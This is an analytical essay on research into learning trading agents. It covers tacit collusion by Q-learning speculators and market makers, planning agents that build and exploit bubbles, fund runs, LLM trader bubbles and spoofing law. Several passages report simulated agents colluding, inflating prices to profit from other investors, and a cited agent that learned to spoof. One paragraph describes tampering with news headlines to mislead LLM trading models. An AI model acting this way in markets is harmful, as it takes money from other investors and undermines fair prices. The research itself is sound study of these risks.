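- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets the price to keep both its own holding and its pricing errors small.

The price is then roughly

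$$p = \bar v + \lambda\,(x_1 + x_2 + u)$$

- $\bar v$ is the average payoff of such contracts.
- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the speculators' orders, and $u$ is the noise traders' order.
- $\lambda$ is the price rise per contract bought.

A speculator who buys $x$ contracts that pay $v$ each earns $(v-p)\,x$. When $I$ speculators compete, each trades $(v-\bar v)/((I+1)\lambda)$. In a cartel that maximised their joint profit, each would trade only $(v-\bar v)/(2I\lambda)$.

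Suppose a contract will pay $1.20 more than average, and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by 10 cents. If we ignore noise traders, the two speculators, A and B, could end up as follows.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $0.80 | $160 | $160 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 300 | 300 | $0.60 | $180 | $180 |
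| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

Both earn more when both hold back, because the price moves less against them. But if B holds back, A does best by buying 450, which costs B $45. Unless something stops A from doing this, the restraint should not last.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how much of the possible gain the agents obtain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^{\text{compete}}}{\pi^{\text{cartel}} - \pi^{\text{compete}}}$$

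where $\pi$ is the average profit. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means the agents do as well as a cartel. In a market with little noise, the agents scored about 0.75. In the example, this corresponds to each buying 350 contracts and earning $175.

When there are few speculators, a high score can mean only a small increase in profit. A cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so a score of 0.75 means about 10% more profit. With nine speculators, a cartel would earn 2.8 times as much as competitors, so even a score of 0.1 would mean 18% more profit. However, the agents' scores generally fell as their number rose from two to nine.

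### Punishment through the price

Economists have long known how rivals can keep holding back from competition when they cannot see each other's actions. Each rival watches the price, and if it moves further than expected if everyone were holding back, they all compete hard for a while before holding back again. Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy.

In the example, A gains $22.50 by buying 450 contracts but loses $20 in each later period when both compete. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment cost A about $37, so it is better off holding back. One period would cost only $19, which is less than A gains by buying.

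The agents start without any such plan. Each sees the last contract's price and payoff, and the payoff of the current contract. It then chooses one of 15 order sizes, and its reward is its trading profit. It isn't told that it has a rival. Dou and colleagues explain how punishment can nevertheless emerge:

1. At first, both agents choose mostly at random. Large orders do well against a random rival. In the example, a rival that buys 350 on average makes 425 the best order.
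2. As the agents explore less, both place large orders. Prices then move strongly and profits shrink, so the estimated value of large orders gradually falls.
3. When the last price move was moderate, the estimate for large orders eventually drops below that for small ones. Both agents switch to small orders in that situation. This keeps the next price move moderate, so the situation repeats and the estimates for small orders rise.
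4. When the last price move was strong, large orders still have the highest estimate. Any unusually strong move therefore sets off a spell of aggressive trading, which works as a punishment.

To check this account, Dou and colleagues disturbed the market after the agents' strategies had settled. They forced one agent to trade more for a single period, and that agent earned more while its rival lost. In the next period both agents traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual.

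They also added unexpected bursts of noise trading that pushed the price further than usual. A burst equal to 0.25% of an agent's normal order had no effect. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led to similar increases in trading in the next period and weaker ones in the period after. The agents react only to the price, so they punish accidental price moves as well as real deviations.

The most convincing test was to train agents that could not see the last price. Their collusive profit fell to zero, even though the market was otherwise the same.

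This mechanism works only if prices reveal how much the speculators traded. If noise traders typically move the price by 50 cents in either direction, a rise of 75 cents instead of 60 is almost no evidence of how much A traded. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators cannot sustain price-trigger collusion when there is too much noise.

They also prove that it fails when there are too few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then cares mostly about setting an accurate price and tries to infer the contract's value from the orders it sees. The speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so the price contains too little information for them to monitor each other.

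### Large orders that agents give up too early

The agents also earned more than competitors in noisy markets, where they could not monitor each other. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, in which the agents discard aggressive strategies after bad luck and then try them too rarely to correct the mistake.

Suppose an agent correctly estimates that a large order earns $182 on average and a small one $180. Its learning rate is 0.01, as in the paper, and for simplicity it ignores later rewards. It places the large order when noise traders happen to buy heavily, and loses $200. The estimate for the large order falls by 1% of the $382 difference, to $178.18, so the agent now ranks the small order higher.

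If noise traders had sold instead, the agent might have earned $564, and the estimate would have risen to $185.82. That estimate would also be wrong, but the agent would keep placing large orders, and ordinary results would pull it back towards $182. After the loss, however, the agent places large orders only when it explores, which it does less and less over time. It would need about 65 average results from large orders before the estimate rose above $180 again.

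Noise can also reduce the profit on small orders, but by less. Over time, the agent therefore becomes too cautious, as if it were averse to risk, even though its reward doesn't penalize risk. Its rival becomes too cautious in the same way, so the price moves less and both earn more than they would if they competed.

When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more in a noisy market, it earned more at its rival's expense. In the next period it went back to its usual order size, and its rival did not react. The agent could have gained by trading more in every period, but it had not learned to.

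| | Price-trigger collusion | Over-pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Response to a forced deviation | Both agents trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusive profit | More collusive profit |
| Effect of a higher discount factor | More collusive profit | Almost none |

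The collusion score therefore fell and then rose as noise increased. The discount factor matters only for price-trigger collusion, because it determines how much an agent values the profits it would lose to later punishment.

The evidence about information-insensitive investors is weaker than the evidence about noise. To simulate a market with few of these investors, Dou and colleagues cut the investors' response to the price from 500 to 5. But at 5, the paper's pricing formula still gives the market maker's estimate of the contract's value a weight of only 0.4%, so accuracy matters little more to the market maker than before. The speculators' orders change much more. They shrink to about a hundredth of their previous size, which makes the same amount of noise about a hundred times larger relative to them. This alone would move the low-noise market into the range where over-pruning starts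 to take over, so the experiment may only have confirmed the effect of noise.

#### Is this collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that to collude is to have a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour instead: the agents earn more than competitors would, and each could gain in the short run by trading more at the others' expense. (Whether such conduct is unlawful is a separate question.)

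I'd call the price-trigger agents' behavior collusion, because punishment deters them from deviating, as a threat does among people. The word is misleading for the over-pruning agents, because nothing enforces their restraint and a slightly better learner would abandon it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research on product prices.

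Neither mechanism is clearly reward exploitation, because these firms trade their own money and want the profit. An over-pruning agent doesn't even maximise its reward, and its owner benefits only because the rival's agent makes the same mistake.

### What collusion costs the market

When speculators trade less aggressively, prices reflect less of their information. In the example, the contract is worth $1.20 more than average. Under competition, the price rises by 80 cents, which leaves an error of 40 cents. At a collusion score of 0.75, the price rises by only 70 cents and the error is 50 cents, a quarter larger.

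Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. In the example, the speculators' orders are 12.5% smaller than under competition, which lowers this measure by 23%. They also report that liquidity is lower when there is more collusion. Both types of collusion had these effects.

In the market with little noise, each of the two speculators earned about 54 per period (in the model's units), and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. By the model's formulas, the speculators would have earned about 49 each if they had competed, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108.

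With much more noise, the speculators again earned about 54 each, but 20 of their combined 108 came from noise traders. With still more noise, the information-insensitive investors earned 16, while noise traders lost 125. The market maker roughly broke even each time.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Speculators collude by trading less, and market makers can do something similar by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would compete this gap away.

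In their basic experiment, two market makers each quote a price for a share that turns out to be worth either $0 or $4, with equal probability. A client who wants to buy one share values it at its true value plus a random amount that reflects personal circumstances, such as an urgent need for the share. The client buys at the lower price if it is no higher than this valuation. If the prices are equal, the market makers split the trade.

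The share is worth $2 on average, but clients are more likely to buy when it is worth $4. To break even despite this adverse selection, a market maker has to charge $2.68. In theory, two market makers are enough to bring the price down to about that level, because each can win the whole trade by charging slightly less than the other.

The agents settled on an average price of $4.97. They ended above the competitive level in all 1,000 runs, each with a million clients.

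At the competitive price of $2.68, about 45 of every 100 clients would buy a share. At $4.97, only about 29 buy one, and each pays $2.29 more. Together they pay about $67 extra, and the other 16 go without a share.

The agents could not have used punishment to keep prices high, because they had no memory of earlier prices or trades. Colliard and colleagues therefore rule out tacit collusion and conclude that the agents failed to learn how profitable undercutting is. If both agents charge $5.00, each earns an average of $0.30 per client. An agent that lowered its price to $4.90 would average $0.59. But on any one client it would earn $4.90, $0.90 or nothing, depending on the share's value and whether the client buys.

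The standard deviation of this profit is about $1.34. (The paper's text gives $1.71, but that matches its variance for a market without adverse selection.) An agent would need about 85 tries at $4.90 before the difference from $0.30 reached two standard errors. The agents explored each price about 90 times on average, but mostly early in training, when the rival was often charging something else.

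When Colliard and colleagues fixed the rival's price at $5.00, the agent learned to charge $4.90, but only after about 46,000 clients. Prices also became much more competitive when the agents never stopped exploring.

Noise has the same effect here as in over-pruning. When clients' personal valuations varied more, profits became less predictable and the agents charged more, even though the competitive price fell. But adverse selection reduced the agents' profit margins, because it makes the largest profits rarer and the agent therefore learns more about the average from each result.

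#### Smaller price steps

When Colliard and colleagues reduced the tick, or minimum price step, from $1.00 to $0.10, the agents' prices rose. A further cut to $0.01 lowered them only slightly. A smaller tick should have helped clients, because it lets a market maker win the whole trade by giving up less.

The reason is that a smaller tick gives the agents more prices to explore. With a tick of $1.00 there are 13 possible prices, and an agent explores each about 960 times. With a tick of $0.01 there are 1,399, and it explores each about nine times. When the researchers adjusted the exploration rate so that the agents tried each price the same number of times whatever the tick size, a smaller tick did lead to lower prices.

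Colliard and colleagues note that Cartea and co-authors also studied tick size with learning market makers, but without adverse selection and with dealers whose products differ. The result above is therefore more relevant to shares, where every dealer sells the same thing. That result also complicates the earlier suggestion that a smaller tick could discourage spoofing by narrowing the gap between bid and offer, because the gap may widen instead if firms don't retrain their agents after the change.

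### Could the results be an artefact of Q-learning?

The most serious objection is that real trading agents may not learn this way. In slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asks whether firms train agents for so long, whether they have enough data, and whether market conditions stay the same while the agents learn.

The length of the simulations supports these doubts. Dou and colleagues ran each one until the agents' strategies had not changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods in total. If a new contract expired every second of the US trading day, the shortest run would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500 years. The market's basic conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

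Dou and colleagues respond that firms train agents in simulators before they trade with real money. This addresses the time that training takes, but not the need to learn alongside a rival. In the experiments, the agents learned together, so each adapted to the other's behaviour. Two real firms would train their agents separately, and each would have to guess how the other's agent behaves. Price-trigger collusion may not work under those conditions, because it requires each agent to respond to a strong price move in a way that its rival has learned to avoid provoking.

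The agents were also nearly identical. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that using the same algorithm was "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion. The researchers argued that real firms might end up with similar agents because they build on similar models or buy from the same supplier.

They also tried several changes to the experiment:

- Giving the two agents different learning rates.
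- Letting the agents choose their own learning rates, through a second layer of Q-learning.
- Replacing the market maker's pricing rule with a Q-learning agent.
- Changing the starting estimates, the exploration rate and the way the simulation divides up possible values.
- Letting the agents remember more of the past, which made price-trigger collusion stronger.

Dou and colleagues report that collusion persisted across a broad range of settings, which makes it unlikely that one arbitrary choice produced the result. But the speculators in their simulations used Q-learning with a simple table of estimates. They leave agents that use neural networks to future work and present their simulations as a "proof of concept".

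Another doubt is whether a firm would simply switch to a better algorithm and take its rivals' profits. In the experiment with the second layer of learning, the agents often settled on less accurate learning rates, although one agent could have gained by improving its own. Colliard and colleagues found something similar when they let market makers choose how much their agents explore. A firm that explores more undercuts its rival for a while, but the rival's agent then lowers its price too, and both earn less. I find this only a partial defence of the results, because it assumes that the rival responds and that no new firm enters with a better agent.

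The objection about long training applies less to over-pruning and the market makers' high prices. The market makers' average price stopped falling after about 20,000 clients. They had explored too little, and less training would probably make this worse. Yang adds that learning agents have also preferred safe options in other economic simulations. One of these, from 1990, did not use Q-learning and was about which goods people come to use as money.

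Better statistical methods could correct these mistakes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, each estimate carries about as much information as an average of the last 200 results. A developer could average over more results, or have the agent retry actions whose value is uncertain. Dou and colleagues traced the bias to high learning rates in the March version of their paper, but called it a general feature of reinforcement learning in the July version. The experiments support the March claim better, because they vary the settings of one algorithm rather than comparing different ones.

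The two mechanisms would also need different remedies. Limiting what agents can remember would make price-trigger collusion harder, since the agents need to remember the last price to monitor each other. But Dou and colleagues warn that simpler agents could be more prone to over-pruning, so a rule against one type of collusion might encourage the other.

### Evidence from live markets

Neither group presents a case of learning agents colluding in a live securities market. Dou and colleagues write that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already behaving cooperatively without human input, but they cite no trading data for this. They also cite a study by Assad and co-authors that links pricing algorithms to higher prices, but it covers ordinary products, not securities.

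Dou and colleagues cite older evidence about people, including Christie and Schultz's work on Nasdaq market makers in the 1990s. These market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between bid and offer wider than it needed to be.

The closest match to the simulations is Brogaard and Garriott's finding that, in Canada, the gap between a stock's bid and offer prices narrowed gradually as more high-frequency market makers began trading it. Standard theory predicts that two competitors are enough to narrow the gap fully, but Colliard and colleagues saw the same gradual decline in simulations as they raised the number of agents from two to ten. The Canadian result is weak evidence of learned behaviour because, as Colliard and colleagues note, trading algorithms followed fixed rules until recently. The firms may have had ordinary reasons to keep the gap wide,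 such as costs that the theory leaves out.

Colliard and colleagues suggest a more distinctive sign to look for. After training their agents, they temporarily made the share's value more volatile, which increases the cost of adverse selection. The agents raised their prices within a few hundred clients. When the researchers made the value less volatile instead, the agents did not lower their prices.

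This happens because an agent that has stopped exploring updates its estimate only for the price it is charging. If profits fall, that estimate drops until another price looks better. If profits rise, the agent has even less reason to change. A regulator could look for this pattern after sudden changes in volatility, though human dealers may also raise prices more quickly than they cut them. The regulator would need to know which firms' agents learn, and when they were last retrained, to attribute the pattern to learning.

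## Simulated bubbles and runs

Tacit collusion takes money from the rest of the market without necessarily destabilizing prices. In other simulations, learning agents push an asset's price far above its value and then let it fall, or all withdraw from a sound fund at once. Some of these agents profit from the disruption, while others lose along with everyone else.

### Building a bubble together

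After their collusion experiments, Dou, Goldstein and Ji turned to agents that plan ahead. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, outlines a market with three important groups:

- Positive-feedback investors buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
- Arbitrageurs trade against prices that are out of line with an asset's value, but they have limited capital.
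- A few informed speculators trade enough to move the price. Learning agents take this role in the simulations.

Suppose two agents, A and B, know that a share is worth $100, and it currently trades at that price. Buying a share raises the price by a cent, selling one lowers it by a cent, and every order trades at the resulting price. Positive-feedback investors buy 70 shares for each dollar the price rose in the previous step. Arbitrageurs can afford to sell only 30.

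| Step | A and B together | Positive-feedback investors | Arbitrageurs | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | | $100.00 |
| 1 | buy 400 | | | $104.00 |
| 2 | wait | buy 280 | sell 30 | $106.50 |
| 3 | sell 400 | buy 175 | | $104.25 |

A and B each bought 200 shares at $104.00 and sold them at $104.25, making $50 each. The price then keeps falling because the positive-feedback investors sell in response to the drop.

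Acting alone, A would lose money. Its purchase of 200 shares would raise the price to $102.00, the other groups' trades would raise it to $103.10, and A's sale would lower it to $101.87. The limit on the arbitrageurs also matters, because if they could sell 280 shares at the second step, they would cancel out the positive-feedback investors' purchases. A and B would then have to sell at $100 and lose $800 each.

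Dou identifies two obstacles to such a scheme. First, once a large bubble has formed, following the plan is no longer in each agent's interest. In the example, if A sells at the second step while B waits, A gets $104.50 a share and makes $100 instead of $50. B then sells at $102.85 and loses $230. Second, a deviation is hard to punish if no large bubble forms, presumably because there is little profit to take away. By contrast, agents that collude by trading less can punish a rival by trading aggressively.

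In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more complex form of the strategy that sustained collusion in quiet markets. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and exploiting them. They could also push a price below its value.

Goldstein presents one such episode in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum. The asset's true value rises, the agents buy until the price exceeds it, and then they sell until the price returns to it. In his slides for the forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the fall a "crash-like reversal". He reports that prices became more volatile and more fragile, but he does not quantify the effect in either the paper or the slides.

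### Planning and longer horizons

The collusion experiments used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, in which an agent responds only to earlier outcomes. The new agents use "coupled" Q-learning, or AI planning, which helps them anticipate how the market will develop. Goldstein doesn't describe the algorithm in detail, but a planning agent usually predicts the results of possible sequences of actions and compares them before acting.

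Planning helps because the bubble is profitable only if an agent buys, waits and sells in that order. A reactive agent has to complete this sequence many times before it learns that the first purchase was worthwhile, and its rival has to do the same at the same moments. The reactive agents in Goldstein's chart did not produce the same pattern of trading, which suggests that the pattern depends on planning and not only on the presence of investors who chase prices.

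A longer horizon can give an agent a reason to create a bubble, because the profit is real cash that arrives late. In the example, A pays $20,800 at the first step and receives $20,850 two steps later. If the reward is A's cash flow, the plan is worthwhile only with a discount factor above about 0.9988 per step, so a more short-sighted agent would leave the market alone. A longer horizon is commonly thought to reduce reward exploitation, because the agent will stop chasing quick gains that lead to larger losses later. This worked for the agent that inflated the paper value of its own shares, since an agent that fully counted the final sale had no reason to buy first.

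So a longer horizon helps when an agent ignores its own future losses. But it doesn't address losses that the reward leaves out, such as those of the positive-feedback investors, and it can give the agent more profitable ways to cause them.

Goldstein argues that experiments like this carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because software doesn't behave differently in a laboratory. That is a fair point about the agents, but the simulated market around them can still differ from a real one. Real trend followers may give up after losing money a few times, and real arbitrageurs can raise more capital once an obvious bubble appears. Real firms also train their agents separately, which raises the same doubt here as it did about collusion.

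### Why one investor's exit drives out others

A run can happen without anyone scheming to cause it. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents acting as mutual fund investors, who must decide whether to redeem their shares now or wait.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, worth $100 today (the paper sets this value to 1). Thirty of them can redeem, and the other 20 never do. The fund has to sell assets quickly to pay for redemptions, so it must give up $125 of assets to raise $100. If $W$ investors redeem, each investor who stays later receives

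$$100 \times \frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W} \times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The fraction is the share of value left after the forced sales.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.6. Staying pays $120 if nobody redeems, $112.50 if 10 others do, $100 if 20 do and about $79 if all 29 do. An investor who expects more than 20 others to redeem should redeem too, even though everyone would be better off if they all stayed. If all 30 redeem, they get $100 each and the 20 remaining investors get $75 each. The run destroys $1,500 of the $6,000 that the investors would have had.

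Below $\theta$ = 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.76, staying is best whatever they do. In between, both a run and no run are stable outcomes, and theory alone cannot tell which will happen. (The economists' term for such a situation is a coordination game.)

The researchers filled the 30 places first with Q-learning agents and then with language-model agents. The Q-learning agents played 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 25 times. Each language-model agent was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, with a written description of the payoffs. In some versions the fund could also default. Staying then paid the full return with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise, so that the average return did not change.

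| | Theory | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No default risk | Run or no run between 0.5 and 0.76 | All redeem below 0.558, all stay above | Some redeem and some stay in the middle range |
| Default risk | No change | Mass redemptions up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Imprecise private information about $\theta$ | Redeem on a signal below 0.572 | More redemptions than theory predicts | Close to theory |

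#### Q-learning agents: bad luck and too little exploration

An investor would be indifferent at 0.558 if every other investor tossed a coin. As in the collusion experiments, each agent first learns what is profitable against rivals that choose at random. Here, all the agents settle on the same answer.

Default risk disrupts this pattern through what Anand and colleagues, following earlier research, call the hot stove effect. Like over-pruning, it makes an agent give up a good action after bad luck. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying then pays $200 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of $160. Even if all the others redeemed, staying would pay about $105 on average, more than the certain $100 from redeeming.

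With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts an agent's estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. After five defaults in a row, the estimate falls from $160 to about $94, and the agent starts to redeem. The chance of five straight defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but the agents play many thousands of rounds. A single good result would lift the estimate back above $100, but the agent now stays only when it chooses at random. By the end of training, it does that in fewer than 1% of rounds, so the mistake can last. A default also lowers the estimates of everyone who stayed at the same time, and each agent that switches to redeeming lowers the payoff for those that remain.

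Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by letting investors recover more in a default while keeping the average return the same. When the recovery rose from $0 to $75, the point at which agents switched from redeeming to staying fell by about 0.2. In a harsher version, where all investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, agents switched at about 0.95, even though redeeming was no longer safe.

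A lower learning rate delayed the runs, but the researchers conclude that it does not prevent them. The delay could be very long. With a rate of 0.01, it would take 47 defaults in a row to bring the estimate from $160 to below $100. Like over-pruning, the runs are partly a result of the settings.

These agents are unlikely to represent many real fund investors. At one decision per trading day, 500,000 rounds would take about 2,000 years, and a person or firm would normally know that a default doesn't change the odds for the next fund. But the experiment does show that a longer horizon wouldn't fix this kind of failure. Each round is separate, so the agent has no future consequences to weigh, and its error is in estimating the current round's payoff.

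#### Language-model agents: sound arithmetic and different guesses

The language-model agents reasoned accurately about the payoffs. In their written reasoning, the agents estimated how many other redemptions would make leaving worthwhile. With default risk and $\theta$ at 0.60, their answer was exactly 20, which is correct. At 0.55, their average answer was 13.6, and the correct value was 13.3.

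The agents disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the most profitable outcome. Others redeemed because they expected the others to be cautious, assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay, or were preparing for the worst. The agents had identical instructions and the model's randomness setting was zero, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to change their reasoning.

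When each agent received its own imprecise signal of $\theta$, this disagreement largely disappeared. The agents recognised a textbook problem, in which each investor redeems if their signal is below some threshold and expects the others to do the same. The agents followed the theory less closely in the one round that the paper describes in detail. With $\theta$ at 0.55 and signals off by up to 0.05, 16 of the 30 agents redeemed, while the paper's formula predicts about 22.

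Fewer agents redeemed when the instructions left out every mention of funds and money. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. The language-model results come from three runs of a single model, so another model, or the same one in a broker's app, might behave differently.

### Attacks on a currency

An attack on a fixed exchange rate has a similar structure. Speculators sell the currency, hoping the central bank will give up defending it. They profit if enough of them sell to make the currency fall, and otherwise lose the cost of the attempt. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yang in which two Q-learning agents faced this choice and their learning could trigger an attack.

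If agents learn here as they did in the fund without default risk, two agents should learn to attack whenever a successful attack would earn more than a failed one would cost. Suppose an attack succeeds only if both join, and that success earns an agent $3 while failure costs it $1. Against a rival that chooses at random, attacking earns $1 on average, so both agents should learn to attack. If success earns $1 and failure costs $3, attacking loses $1 on average, so both should learn to stay out.

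The hot stove effect should work in the opposite direction here from how it works in the fund, because the safe choice is to do nothing. A few failed attacks could lead an agent to stop attacking permanently. Whether bad luck makes learning agents more dangerous to a market therefore depends on which action has the certain payoff.

In a 2004 experiment by Heinemann and co-authors, people played this game and mostly followed a threshold, as theory predicts. When they all knew the state of the economy, they attacked somewhat more readily than the theory of private signals implies, which moved them towards the more profitable outcome. The Q-learning agents in the fund departed from theory in the same direction when they all knew $\theta$ and there was no default risk. Their threshold was 0.558, between the theoretical 0.572 and the most profitable value, 0.5. With imprecise private signals or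 default risk, they departed in the other direction and redeemed more than theory predicts.

### Bubbles among language-model traders

Language models can produce bubbles without any training on trading rewards. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) adapted a classic laboratory market in which people often trade an asset far above its value. Each of the 20 agents started with four shares and 100 units of cash and was instructed to maximise its earnings. Cash earned 5% interest per round and a share paid an average dividend of 0.70, so a share was worth 14 throughout. After three practice rounds, the agents traded for 20 rounds.

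On average, the price rose above the share's value of 14 and later fell back, as it tends to when people trade. But the models differed greatly. In markets made up only of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically off by almost 11, or about three quarters of the share's value. GPT-4o Mini did nearly as badly. DeepSeek V3 and the newer Llama 3.3 70B kept the price almost exactly at 14.

The bubbles grew because the agents expected recent price rises to continue. After a 10% price rise, an agent's forecast for the change over the next ten rounds went up by about 6 percentage points. The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Their orders raised the price further, which seemed to confirm the forecasts.

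Ouyang and Sui report that this habit appeared across models, whatever the size of the bubble. In the DeepSeek V3 markets, though, the price hardly moved, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

Mixing two models sometimes produced a smaller bubble, but in some pairings the bubble was as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Instructions also had a strong effect. Telling the agents to avoid certain biases made bubbles smaller, and encouraging those biases made them larger.

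The market had one auction per round and no short selling (selling borrowed shares to bet on a fall). An agent that recognised a bubble could sell its own shares, but once it had none left, it could do nothing more to bring the price down. The models with the worst bubbles date from 2024, and current models may behave differently, since Llama 3.3 did much better than Llama 3.1. But newer models may do better only because they recognise the famous experiment from their training data.

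### Profiting from instability or reacting alike

These episodes look similar because many agents buy or sell at the same time and the price moves sharply, but they differ in whether the instability increases the agents' rewards. In the bubble example, A and B finish $50 ahead, so they have an incentive to repeat the trade. In the fund with $\theta$ at 0.8, each Q-learning agent that joins a run gives up $60 on average. The stop orders that deepened the 2010 crash are more like the fund example, because their owners did not profit from triggering one another's orders.

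The cause of the instability affects which remedies might help. If agents lose money because they all react alike, each firm has its own reason to fix the problem. But if agents profit from the instability, training them better makes it worse.

The experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji is the only one here that clearly supports the idea that agents learn to profit from instability as a group. Ouyang and Sui's bubbles arose mainly from similar expectations. However, agents wrote during the bubbles of chasing momentum and riding the bubble, so some seem to have known that the price was too high and hoped to sell in time. Nothing suggests that they built the bubble together for that purpose.

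Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) describe a simpler source of instability in a theoretical market with rational investors and a Q-learning trader. The trader buys more when past trading has paid off, its purchases move prices, and those prices shape what it learns next. This loop makes prices more volatile without any coordination. Even with this volatility, the investors can be better off on average if they badly want to share their risks, because the trader takes on some of them.

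*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to either cause, despite its agents' names. The researchers trained a "manipulator" and a "retail herd-follower" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They wrote the behaviour into the rewards by giving the manipulator a bonus for every change in its position and the herd-follower one for siding with the recent trend. Each agent also trained alone on recorded prices that its trades could not move, so it could not manipulate anyone or set off a herd.

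The herd-follower had the most frequent bad spells and the manipulator the longest, but these were hours when the agent's own returns fell below −2%, not disturbances in the market. Each setup was trained only once, and the researchers judged the runs partly by eye. The agent meant to be rational had a reward that penalised volatility, and with one of the two training methods it learned to hold nothing in two of the three currencies.

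Evidence from live markets is limited to signs that investors are becoming more alike. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on a study by Meng and Chen of New York University, which covered nearly one million fund holdings. Portfolios grew more similar as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more, though other trends in those years could have contributed. If a run began, this similarity would mean more funds selling the same shares. Using different models may not make investors' decisions much more varied. *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, by klementoninvesting, describes simulations by Andrew Lo and co-authors in which seven language models assessed a stock in 64 scenarios, and the more capable models gave more uniform answers.

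Agents that react in the same way can also become targets for traders who profit from instability, as the positive-feedback investors became targets for A and B. In a test described by The Straits Times, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built ten trading models that used language models to read financial news. All ten were vulnerable to barely visible changes to headlines, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. In the worst case, tampering with the news about one stock on one day cut a model's return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points.

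## Manipulation law and agents that have no intent

An agent that learns to mislead other traders can harm them as much as a person who does it on purpose. But many bans on manipulation depend on intent, and a trading agent may have no intentions that a court would recognise. In the criminal case *United States v. Coscia*, software placed the orders, and much of the prosecutors' proof of intent depended on a human designer.

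### How prosecutors proved what Coscia intended

Michael Coscia traded futures with two programs that he had commissioned from a programmer, Jeremiah Park. For about ten weeks from August 2011, the programs placed small orders on one side of the order book and much larger ones on the other. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal court's opinion, describes one round in copper futures:

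1. The program offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, above the market price.
2. It placed large bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750. The price rose, and the five contracts sold.
3. It then bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and placed large offers, 184 contracts in all, at $3.2770 and $3.2765.
4. The price fell, the program bought its five contracts, and it cancelled the large offers.

The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts comes to $62.50. Coscia's programs did this tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million.

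The main question on the spoofing charge was whether Coscia, when he placed the large orders, intended to cancel them. He argued that they were real orders, which anyone could trade against, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders.

His trading records were evidence against this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of the large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

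Park explained why in his testimony. He said Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, as soon as one of them began to fill, or once the small order had filled completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had such protection, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

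The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeal court upheld the verdict in August 2017. It accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but found that the evidence was enough as a whole.

### What a self-taught agent leaves behind

If Byrd's agent, which was rewarded for profit and learned to spoof, had placed the same orders, the trading records might have looked much the same. But nobody would have asked for a decoy or written the rules for cancelling, so there would be no testimony like Park's.

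The agent's own estimates would not provide the missing evidence of intent. Suppose that when it posts a large bid, there is a 5% chance that the bid trades and the agent loses $400, and a 95% chance that other traders raise their prices and it gains $100. The average is $75, and a Q-learning agent stores only that number for the bid. An honest bid that makes money by trading could have the same estimate.

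An investigator with a copy of the agent and its simulator could force a bid to trade and check whether the reward falls. This would distinguish a genuine bid from one that is rewarded only if it goes unfilled, which is the closest thing such an agent has to an intent to cancel. But the test only shows a pattern in the agent's behavior, and the law punishes people and firms.

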